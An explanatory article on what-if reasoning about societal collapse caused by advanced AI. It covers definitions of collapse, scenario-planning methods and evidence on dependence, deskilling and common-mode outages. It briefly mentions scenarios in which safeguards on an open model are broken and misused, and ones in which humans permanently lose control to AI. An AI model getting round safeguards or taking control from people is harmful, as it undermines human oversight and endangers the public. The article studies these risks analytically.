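# Scenarios of societal collapse caused by advanced AI, and what such what-if reasoning can show

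## What do "collapse" and "what-if reasoning" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, planning, translating or programming. Some writers argue that more advanced AI could bring down the societies that come to depend on it. Others argue that the AI systems themselves, or a future society that they run, would break down. Nobody has observed either outcome, so most of the arguments use what-if reasoning, in which the writer assumes that something happens and reasons about what would follow. People use "collapse" for both a bad year on the stock market and the end of the human species, and a what-if story may be a prediction, a warning or only an exercise.

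### How scholars define collapse

The usual starting point is the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which holds that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means how many different ranks, occupations and institutions a society has and how much it coordinates them. The level is established if the society had held it, or had been developing toward it, for more than one or two generations, and the loss is rapid if it takes no more than a few decades. Tainter classed slower or smaller losses as weakness and decline. His definition applies to bands of foragers as well as empires. The signs of collapse he listed include less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade, less flow of information and a smaller territory under one government.

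Tainter's list describes a failure of organisation and does not mention deaths. In a second definition from the same book, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, the structure that provides services to the population loses capability or disappears. Tainter (2006) shortened the idea to "rapid simplification", while Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, still opens a survey of collapse research with the 1988 wording. Tainter also argues that societies collapse because added complexity brings shrinking returns, but one can accept his definition without accepting that explanation.

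Jared Diamond, a physiologist known for his books on the fates of societies, defined collapse in *Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies* (2000) as a drastic local fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both. The definition in his 2005 book, which he summarises in RealKM's *Collapse*, also requires the fall to cover a considerable area and last for an extended time.

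Luke Kemp, who studies global risks at Cambridge, uses a stricter definition in *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025). He has separate terms for the failure of a government (state collapse), an economy (economic collapse) and a population (a bust, or population collapse). He speaks of societal collapse only when all of these happen together, fairly fast and for a long time. A society that collapses in this way loses its hierarchy and dense settlements, and no longer captures large amounts of energy. Societal collapse is rare by this definition. The average state in history lasted 326 years, by Kemp's count, and most states ended without a societal collapse.

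The three definitions agree about the fall of Rome but differ on other cases. An epidemic that killed half the people of a country but left its courts, markets and ministries working would be a collapse by Diamond's wording, but not by Tainter's or Kemp's. When Somalia lost its central government in 1991, it showed one of Tainter's signs of collapse, the loss of central control, while Kemp classes the case as state collapse. Tainter and Kemp also differ about pace. Tainter allowed a few decades, while Kemp includes the break-up of the Late Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, which took somewhat less than a century. But Tainter also called the end of Rome a collapse, and by Kemp's reckoning that was about as slow, so Tainter's limit can hardly be strict.

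Here "societal collapse" means a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's organisation and capacity, such as government, trade, specialised work and essential services. This is Tainter's definition, with the requirement from Diamond and Kemp that the loss be lasting. Tainter's version suits the subject because arguments about AI mostly concern who does a society's work and how its parts coordinate, and several describe scenarios with no deaths at the start. Duration matters because a computer failure can be sudden and nationwide but last only a few days. The definition sets no numerical threshold. Diamond conceded, in a passage that *Notes on Jared Diamond's 'Collapse'* quotes, that it becomes arbitrary to decide how drastic a decline must be to count as collapse, and nobody has since found a threshold that settles the borderline cases.

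The definition also does not imply that collapse leaves everyone worse off. Kemp reports that a decade after the Somali state fell, deaths in childbirth had dropped by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent, and that on most measures Somalis had improved relative to people in more stable neighbouring countries. According to Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), some readers complain that he exaggerates both the harm governments do and the benefits of their fall. Somalia had also lost a brutal dictatorship, so it is a poor guide to what people in a well-run country would lose. Kemp notes that past collapses hit cities much harder than the countryside, and more than half of humanity now lives in cities. Anyone who argues that AI would cause collapse, and that collapse would cause mass suffering, therefore needs to explain how people would live afterwards.

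### What collapse is not

In a recession, output falls and jobs disappear, but the institutions that organise work stay in place. According to Diamond's summary, most people would not call the temporary American downturn of 2008 a collapse, or the temporary fall in Ireland's population during the famine of 1846 to 1851. Even a disaster as terrible as the famine is therefore not necessarily a collapse in his sense. A society can recover from a disaster if it keeps, or can soon restore, its capacity to function.

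Societies can also recover from a collapse, though more slowly. By Kemp's figures, Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, and it has 2.8 million today. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi that flourished around 1050, emptied and never revived. Irreversible collapse here means the permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilisation. Even Cahokia's fall does not meet that definition, because much of its culture lived on in other Native American communities. Past collapses were local, and people elsewhere could carry on or rebuild. Peace Magazine reports that Kemp fears the breakdown of today's single, connected world system might be permanent, but no past case can confirm this.

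Human extinction means that no people remain alive anywhere. According to Diamond, some Polynesian islands, including Henderson and Necker, lost every inhabitant, but other Polynesian societies continued for centuries. If humans permanently lost control to AI, they might survive, and even live comfortably, while AI systems made the decisions that shape the future and nobody had a realistic way to regain control. Government and services might run better than before, in which case society would not have collapsed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as three separate endpoints that may overlap.

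Writers can shift from one of these outcomes to another without noticing. Suppose that a faulty update to an AI system stops card payments across a country for four days. Shops close, some families go hungry and businesses lose a great deal of money. This would be good evidence that many businesses share one weak point, but not that the country was unable to restart payments, since it did so on the fifth day. To argue that such a failure could cause collapse, a writer would have to explain why repairs would fail, why cash and credit would not fill the gap, and why government and trade would stay down for years. To argue that it could cause extinction, the writer would also have to explain how it would kill people who don't depend on card payments, such as subsistence farmers.

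### Does society collapse, or does the AI?

"AI will lead to collapse" can mean that a human society collapses and AI is a cause. The AI might fail after a country has come to depend on it, or it might work so well that people lose their wages and firms lose their customers.

"Collapse" can also mean that the AI itself breaks down. Model collapse, for example, is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train AI models on the output of earlier models. On a larger scale, some writers imagine a society in which AI systems hold public office and run companies, and ask whether it would be stable.

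Evidence that AI models are failing is not, by itself, evidence that society will fail. If every AI model became worse next year, a society that had kept its trained staff and older procedures would lose time and money but continue to function. A writer who argues that failing AI would bring down a society has to show that the society depends on AI and has no substitute at hand. If a society run by AI broke down, its people might starve, or they might regain control they had lost, and the word "collapse" covers both outcomes.

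### The parts of a what-if argument

A what-if argument has an assumption, a mechanism, intermediate steps and an outcome. The payments example can be extended to show all four. The assumption is that a country has abolished cash, one AI system handles every payment, and that system fails for two months. The mechanism is that people cannot buy anything and unpaid suppliers stop delivering. In the intermediate steps, shops run out of stock, workers leave their posts to look for food, and power stations and waterworks lose their staff. The outcome is that the government loses control for decades.

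Each of these parts can fail separately. Perhaps no country would abolish cash entirely, or suppliers would deliver on credit for two months, as firms often do for shorter periods. The early steps might also all occur without leading to the outcome, because hunger and a weakened government in March do not by themselves leave a country without a government twenty years later.

A historical case can support one mechanism in a collapse scenario without supporting the whole chain of events. The people of Pitcairn and Henderson relied on trade with Mangareva, an island about 300 miles away, and Diamond reports that their societies died out after Mangareva lost its forests. They failed because their supplier did. But Henderson probably never had more than 50 inhabitants, and it had no second supplier. A large country has stocks, neighbours and engineers, and anyone making the argument about payments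 has to settle whether those would be enough.

The conclusion also depends heavily on things the writer does not mention. In the example, nobody prints emergency vouchers, the army does not distribute food and no foreign government sends help. A writer may have good reasons for leaving out such responses, but leaving them out is still an assumption. Even if every step holds, the scenario shows only that collapse would follow from the failure, not how likely the failure is.

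### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

Whether a disturbance grows or dies away depends largely on feedback, which occurs when the effects of a change act back on the change itself. For example, a rumour that shops are about to run out of toilet paper leads some people to buy extra. The shelves then look bare, which persuades more people to buy extra. This is reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Meanwhile, the shops order more stock and limit each customer to one pack, and households with full cupboards stop buying. These responses are balancing feedback, because the shortage triggers them and they reduce it.

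Both loops usually run at once, and their speed matters as much as their strength. If the delivery arrives on Tuesday, the panic has little lasting effect. If it takes a month, people may start hoarding rice as well. Most collapse arguments contain a reinforcing loop, and people often disagree about whether the balancing responses would come too late or be too weak.

### Scenarios, forecasts and other forms

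A scenario is a sequence of possible future events that a writer describes without claiming it will happen. The two-month payments failure is an example. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, and readers can later check it against events. Peace Magazine cites an estimate in Kemp's book of a 20 to 50 per cent chance of global societal collapse before 2100. That is a forecast, though it may not be possible to check it until 2100. A scenario becomes a forecast when its writer attaches a probability to it, and readers sometimes treat a scenario as a forecast just because it includes dates.

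Thought experiments test an idea, and they may use conditions that could never occur. For example, we could imagine a country where AI does all the work perfectly and forever, and ask whether its citizens still govern themselves. The answer would clarify what we mean by self-government even if no such country is possible.

A stress test examines the practical effects of a severe shock. For example, a central bank might assume that every payment system is down for a week and work out which banks would run short of money, and on which day. The central bank does not have to think the shock is likely, because it wants to find weak points while there is time to repair them. The result is useful at almost any probability, though the probability still affects how much to spend on repairs.

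A formal model states its assumptions as equations or as a computer program, and the results follow by calculation. A very small model of the toilet-paper panic could say that if *h* people hoard on one day, *g* times *h* people hoard on the next. If *g* is 1.2, hoarding roughly doubles in four days. If *g* is 0.8, it falls by more than half in the same time. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured *g*, and the model assumes that it stays fixed while shops and customers react. A formal model can show exactly what its assumptions imply, but not whether they describe any real place.

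### AI in late 2026

The arguments about collapse depend on only a few facts about present-day AI. As of October 2026, developers sell agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as running programs or searching files, without a person approving each one. Companies and public bodies use AI in ordinary work, and many rely on models from the same small group of developers. No country has handed its government or its economy over to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that many of the proposed scenarios depend on abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise.

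## How are scenarios about advanced AI built?

Most scenarios about advanced AI use methods that planners first developed to think about nuclear war and the oil trade. Two of those planners, Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack, had different aims for their scenarios, and writers about AI have adopted both.

### Kahn at RAND

Kahn was an American strategist who studied nuclear war in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no past cases to learn from. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) begins the history of his method with a distinction that Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann drew in 1957. They distinguished statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation and which analysts can calculate with, from real uncertainty, which comes from differences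 in people's assumptions and aims, such as how they weigh civilian lives against military ones. Kahn and Mann thought that no calculation could capture real uncertainty.

Kahn wrote scenarios to deal with real uncertainty. By Fosbrook's account, each one had to answer how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The word "scenario" came from Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked for RAND. In Hollywood it had meant the outline of a proposed film, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024).

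Kahn attached no probabilities to his scenarios because he regarded them as strictly hypothetical. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, reports that Kahn used them to convince the US Air Force that different routes to nuclear war could lead to many outcomes, some desirable and some not.

### Wack at Shell

Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's work and wanted to try it in business. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes an early attempt at the company's French branch. He built four futures from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up its oil market. These gave managers only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. But by studying the uncertainties closely, the planners began to see which outcomes were already settled.

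Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, after heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, people downstream can work out which day the water will reach each town. In the oil market, Saudi Arabia was about to earn more than it could usefully spend, so Wack's team expected it to leave oil in the ground while demand rose, which would push prices up.

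In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers several scenarios with an oil supply crisis in 1975, and others in which oil stayed plentiful. One of the hopeful scenarios depended on what the planners called three miracles: large discoveries in every oil region at once, producer countries happy to use up their reserves, and no war or accident that required spare supply. The planners included it to show managers how much they had to assume to stay optimistic. But no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack concluded that his real task was to change how managers pictured the world, and that a good document alone would not do this.

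The oil crisis came in October 1973, well before the date in Shell's scenarios. Wack credits the scenarios with preparing Shell for it, but he ran the programme, and Fosbrook questions whether they led directly to better strategy or financial success. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. A scenario does not have to be likely to help analysts explore events without precedent, as Kahn wanted, or to get managers to question what they already believed, as Wack wanted.

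### Futures placed on two axes

Many planners still use the form of Wack's French exercise. They list the forces that could shape the future, pick two that seem both important and uncertain, and give each two extreme values. They write a short story about each of the four resulting futures, and can then ask whether a policy would work in all of them.

The choice of axes determines much of the result, because everything else either stays fixed or changes only to suit the story. Someone worried about collapse might choose how heavily a country depends on AI and how many suppliers it has. If she chose how fast AI improves and who owns it, she might never ask whether anyone could still do the work without AI. The square also leaves out time, so the author has to explain separately how a society would reach each of the four outcomes.

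### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, places five scenarios on a diagram whose axes are the speed of AI progress and how far a single actor dominates development. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined the axes precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate.

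The axes are mainly a guide for readers. The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios from a longer list of factors using morphological analysis, which involves listing the possible states of each factor and examining their combinations. The team first studied earlier scenario projects, including RAND's work on military technology, Shell's energy scenarios and a 2021 story about AI by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It drew facts about AI from sources such as the research group Epoch AI and the International AI Safety Report.

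The team used this material to list 25 factors that could change important policy decisions. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

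The team did not build separate scenarios around job losses, which it treated as a consequence of other factors, or around a global economic crisis or a public backlash, which it treated as causes that act through those factors. All three could still appear in the stories. Many arguments about collapse start from these three, so the five scenarios may not cover them fully.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed that the US and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up AI research, and that rule alone removes 128 combinations. It also dropped the cases in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because misuse mattered more for policy and to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not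 because it thought these cases unlikely. If freely available models lead to serious misuse in the finished scenarios, that is partly a result of this selection and is not evidence about such models.

The team grouped what remained into about ten storylines and drafted them year by year. Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought the rivals might settle into a long, tense standoff, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each. The review was a real check on plausibility but not an entirely independent one, because one reviewer, Kokotajlo, had written one of the team's models.

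The study includes graphs of computing power and of AI's ability to do AI research. The team chose different growth rates to fit each scenario, so the graphs make the scenarios easier to compare but are not evidence for them. The team decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously.

In one of the Plateau endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, researchers break the safeguards on a freely available AI model in December 2027. Criminals use altered copies to attack shops, delivery networks and town governments. By the middle of 2028, the major powers have banned the open release of such models, and the EU has created a cyber police force. Society becomes more suspicious but does not collapse. The scenario assumes that governments respond within months, and the same attack might end very differently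 if they took five years.

### Dated narratives

One way to build a scenario is to write a dated narrative, which starts in the present and moves forward. The author needs a description of the world today, some trends and an idea of what each important actor wants. At each date, the author chooses one of several things that could happen next. The result is a single chain of events, such as *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of AI that outperforms people.

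Putting dates on events makes the author consider how quickly each could happen. For example, a government cannot use a safety test in March if nobody invents it until June. But the reader sees only the path the author chose. The Centre for Future Generations partly avoids this limitation by giving two endings the same beginning. In Plateau, the endings differ in whether one company's huge training run in 2027 succeeds, which shows how much depends on that event. Most turning points in a dated narrative still have no alternative version.

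Some writers use scenarios to recommend a course of action. According to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out policies for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### Retrospectives and pre-mortems

In a retrospective, the author imagines a future and writes as someone living there and looking back. Kahn told stories as if people in the future had written them, according to *Scenario planning* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A recent example is Citrini Research's 2026 memo, which looks back from 2028 on an economic crisis caused by AI.

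In a scenario told in retrospect, the author chooses the outcome first and then finds causes for it. This can bring out changes too gradual for people to notice day to day, such as councils ceasing to train clerks over a decade. However, the author has little reason to mention events that made the outcome less likely, since the narrator already knows they didn't prevent it.

The psychologist Gary Klein turned the same idea into a short exercise for teams, the pre-mortem. Before a project begins, the leader announces that it has failed disastrously. Each member privately writes down reasons for the failure, and the group then collects them and changes the plan. Because the leader has already declared the failure, members can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. The exercise produces a list of weak points, usually without a story connecting them. The team does not learn how likely each one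 is, and would have to ask separately why the project might succeed.

### Role-played exercises

In a role-playing exercise, several people produce the story together. RAND used wargames in many defence studies from the 1950s. According to OpAnalytics, naval wargamers had begun to use "scenario" to mean a game's starting situation by 1966. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise about the development of advanced AI, players act as governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research projects over several turns, and facilitators decide the results. The organisers choose the roles, the starting situation and the rules about what AI can do.

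The players may react to one another in ways that a lone author would not have thought of. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, runs its own exercise. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that players pursue the goals of their roles, so the story is less likely to depend on someone ignoring an obvious advantage. A reader commented on the essay that real leaders often act from ego or whim, and that treating countries as rational is risky.

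A more serious problem for studying collapse is that only people with a role can act. If nobody plays the engineers, shopkeepers or town officials, their repairs and improvisations happen only if a facilitator thinks of them. A single game also shows what one group did on one day, and another group might act differently.

### Informal forum stories

Some writers follow no formal method. They post a story on an internet forum, and readers criticise it in the comments. One example is "Slopworld 2035", which is set in a future full of unreliable AI. The writer needs only a mechanism and some characters or events to illustrate it. Such stories are quick to write and can draw attention to a risk that larger projects have missed, but they may lack a list of assumptions, an alternative ending and any review before publication.

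Short stories of this kind also appear in research reports. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses them so that readers have the same risk in mind. In one, hackers release a computer virus that spreads through AI systems in banking, health care and defence. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and economic collapse and political instability follow. The story is only four sentences long, so it explains why recovery is slow but leaves out what banks or emergency services do in the meantime. Martin also scores the scenarios for likelihood and severity, and says that the scores come from intuition.

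### One outage told in two ways

The form of a scenario can change the conclusion even when the question stays the same. Suppose a third of a country's local councils use one AI service to process welfare payments, and the service fails on 1 March 2030 and returns on 31 March. What would happen?

A dated narrative might go like this. On the first day, staff expect the service to return by evening. By the third day, councils have turned to rival services, which slow down under the extra demand. In the second week, the government tells councils to repeat February's payments and correct any errors later. Retired clerks come back to handle new claims. The service returns at the end of the month, and councils clear the backlog by June. Some families have gone into debt, and two councils face lawsuits. The author concludes that the outage was costly but the country could cope, and recommends a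 standing rule for repeating payments in an emergency.

Now suppose an official inquiry in 2040 is trying to explain why the country's local government broke down. It finds that councils had dismissed most of their clerks by 2029 and that February's payment records were stored inside the failed service. Families went unpaid, crowds attacked council offices, and many of the remaining staff resigned. Residents who no longer received services stopped paying local taxes, so the councils could not afford to hire replacements. The author concludes that the outage started a collapse, and recommends that councils keep trained clerks.

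The two authors assumed different things about the clerks and the records, and the form of each story encouraged its author's assumptions. The first author had to ask every few days what people would do next, so responses came easily to mind. The second had to reach a breakdown, so any response that would have prevented it had to fail. An inquiry into why the outage did so little harm would have found spare staff and good backups. None of these stories can show where real councils keep their payment records, but a council could find out by asking its supplier.

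### Why write a concrete story?

In 1967, Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener gave their reasons for using scenarios, in a passage that appears in Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They argued that analysts who stick to abstract ideas can avoid awkward details. These analysts study no particular set of details because none seems worth studying, although even a few arbitrary cases would help. Kahn and Wiener also thought that invented cases could partly make up for a shortage of real ones. However, an invented case contains only what its author put there, so it can't supply the unexpected facts that a real case may contain.

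The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about policy. If someone who says the US should beat China to advanced AI writes out that scenario, they have to decide what the US would do with its lead over the following year. They may discover that there is no plan.

Writing a scenario can also expose contradictions. In one draft the group had the US and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. It went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology. The group says this changed its real policy priorities, which is good evidence that the exercise can be useful. The scenario can't show whether such a programme would succeed, because its author decides the outcome.

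A detailed story also gives critics something specific to dispute. They can argue that a company would have acted differently in a particular month, or ask what would happen if its chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator. Kahn and Wiener thought that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion, if only by showing that it was unrealistic.

The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A builder needs a blueprint to deserve the job, but having one is not enough. The comparison is fair but limited, because an engineer can calculate from a blueprint whether a roof will hold, while nobody can calculate from a scenario whether governments and companies would act as it describes.

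The group also admits that concrete stories have drawbacks. Writers may become too confident in a future they have described in detail, and readers cannot easily tell which details the writer is sure of or which ones the conclusion depends on. In the first outage story, critics could argue at length about whether two councils would really face lawsuits, although the conclusion depends much more on whether councils could still read February's payment records.

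## Could dependence on AI leave a society unable to function when it fails?

In the dependence argument, hospitals, banks, power companies and ministries give AI more of their essential tasks because it works well. Their staff lose the skill of doing those tasks themselves, new staff never learn it, and managers stop paying for backup systems that nobody uses. Many services come to rely on the same few models and suppliers, and then one failure spreads across them. Recovery is slow because the people who could have done the work have retired or forgotten how, and government and trade break down permanently before services are restored. The evidence for the middle steps is fairly good, but there is very little evidence for the final collapse of government and trade.

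AI does not have to be hostile for its failure to harm a society that depends on it. In a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into critical infrastructure and defence. They argue that ordinary malfunctions could happen there even if researchers learned to make AI pursue exactly the goals people intend. They think it very likely that society will eventually face a threat of losing control of AI, but they do not quantify the risk or judge how likely any particular scenario is.

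### Forster's Machine

In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people live alone in underground rooms, and one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. The experts who understood the whole Machine are dead. They left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them. Society has also given up the respirators people need to visit the surface, because respectable people see no reason to go there.

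The Machine decays slowly. The music develops gasping noises, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater begins to stink. People complain about each defect until they get used to it, which removes the balancing feedback that might have led to a repair. When beds stop appearing all over the world, the committee responsible for repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. People in Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works. Finally all communication fails without warning, then the light and air fail, and people die in the tunnels.

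Forster's story has most of the modern argument: lost understanding, an abandoned backup, a single supplier, and a repair system that depends on the thing it repairs. He also made recovery impossible by leaving the world with no second Machine and no country that lives without one. The door is one of the few things in the main character's room that still work, because it has a simple hinge and needs no power from France. The civilisation ends, but humanity continues because some people have survived on the surface.

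### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) found a similar problem in real industrial plants where machines control the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, including handling emergencies.

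Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated process may have become a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when they need more skill than usual because the process is behaving strangely, and they do so without an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time. Watching the screens does not keep them ready either, because even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

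Bainbridge also pointed out that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and that their successors would not have the same skills. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well. If a failure would develop too fast for any person to handle, she thought the plant needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

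Practice can keep skills from decaying, which is why airlines send pilots to simulators to rehearse emergencies. But an airline knows which skills its pilots would need, while a ministry that has given AI thousands of small office tasks may not know which ones its staff should practise.

### Do experts lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure, and in trials it has helped doctors find adenomas in more patients. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in a Lancet journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had worked with the AI performed without it.

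Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for only some colonoscopies, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

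This kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over the winter. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection after AI arrived. However, Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure also stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before AI and 0.063 after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

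A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before and 36.3 per cent after. Neither change was statistically significant.

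Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, but they did not measure unaided work during the months of AI use, so their trial cannot show that skills fell and then recovered. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise.

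If skill returns with practice, a hospital that lost its AI would struggle for a few weeks or months. Even if AI fully explains the Polish result, those doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of patients. Missing more adenomas could lead to deaths, but the dependence argument holds only if doctors can no longer do the job at all.

### Do beginners still learn?

People cannot recover a skill with a little practice if they never learned it. The experimental evidence is more consistent here. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in maths practice than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Students given a version that offered hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers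 largely avoided this loss, so the way a school uses AI matters a great deal.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over almost three years. It reports that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The researchers inferred AI's effect from differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and in whether someone was supervising, rather than by assigning students to use it.

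People may also become less willing to try. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants practised fraction problems with or without AI and then did three more on their own. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more. The experiment was meant to exclude people who could not do fractions, but some might have passed the screening by copying the AI's answers. The researchers addressed this problem in a second experiment.

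The puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is weaker evidence of harm because participants chose whether to ask for AI help, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often. People who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for people who had not. People's performance with AI also overstated what they could do without it, so a manager who sees only the assisted work could easily miss a loss of skill.

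All these experiments measure individuals doing short tasks. A society also keeps its skills in textbooks, training colleges, neighbouring countries and the memories of retired workers. The loss of skills might build up slowly. Suppose 4 per cent of the people in an occupation leave each year, and none of their replacements learns to work without AI. After ten years about two-thirds of the staff could still work without it, and after thirty years fewer than a third. Employers would have decades to notice the loss, but little reason to check for it while the AI worked.

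### Shared causes and cascades

Lost skill matters much less if failures stay small and separate, because staff from one place can help another. The argument therefore also depends on many services failing together. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a few leading models and datasets dominate the field. This makes shared faults plausible, but it does not show how many hospitals or power companies would stop working if one model failed.

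Suppose that payments, hospital records, grid control, food deliveries and emergency calls each fail in 1 per cent of weeks. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail in the same week is 0.01 multiplied by itself five times:

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion.

If five services each fail in 1 per cent of weeks, independently of one another, all five will fail in the same week about once in 190 million years. Now suppose that all five use the same AI model, and that a tenth of each one's failures come from a fault in the model that stops them all. The shared fault occurs in 0.1 per cent of weeks, so all five fail together about once in 1,000 weeks, or once in 19 years. This is ten million times as often as before, but checking the services one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still fails in 1 per cent of weeks.

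Even if engineers removed every fault that affects only one service, all five would still fail together about once in 1,000 weeks. Cutting the shared faults from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would reduce that to about once in 10,000 weeks. The example is harsher than most real cases because it assumes that a shared fault always stops every service. In practice, customers use different versions and settings, so a fault may affect only some of them.

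This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail because they share a component or a weakness. In a cascade, one system fails and brings down others that depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the two can occur together, but that simultaneous failures alone are not enough to establish a cascade.

A simple model shows when a cascade dies out. If each failed service brings down *r* others on average, and *r* is less than 1, a single failure leads on average to this many failures in total:

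1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

When *r* is 0.5, the total is two services, and when *r* is 0.9, it is ten. When *r* is above 1, the failure may keep spreading until few working services are left.

The value of *r* depends on how long the first failure lasts. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can ignore a power cut on the first day but not on the fourth. Shops have stock, and households have some food and cash. As these reserves run out, *r* rises, so a long outage can spread in ways that a short one cannot.

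### What real outages show

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included many in airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Six days after the failure, CrowdStrike said that more than 97 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were back online. This was a clear common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once, although the fault lay in an ordinary configuration file rather than an AI model.

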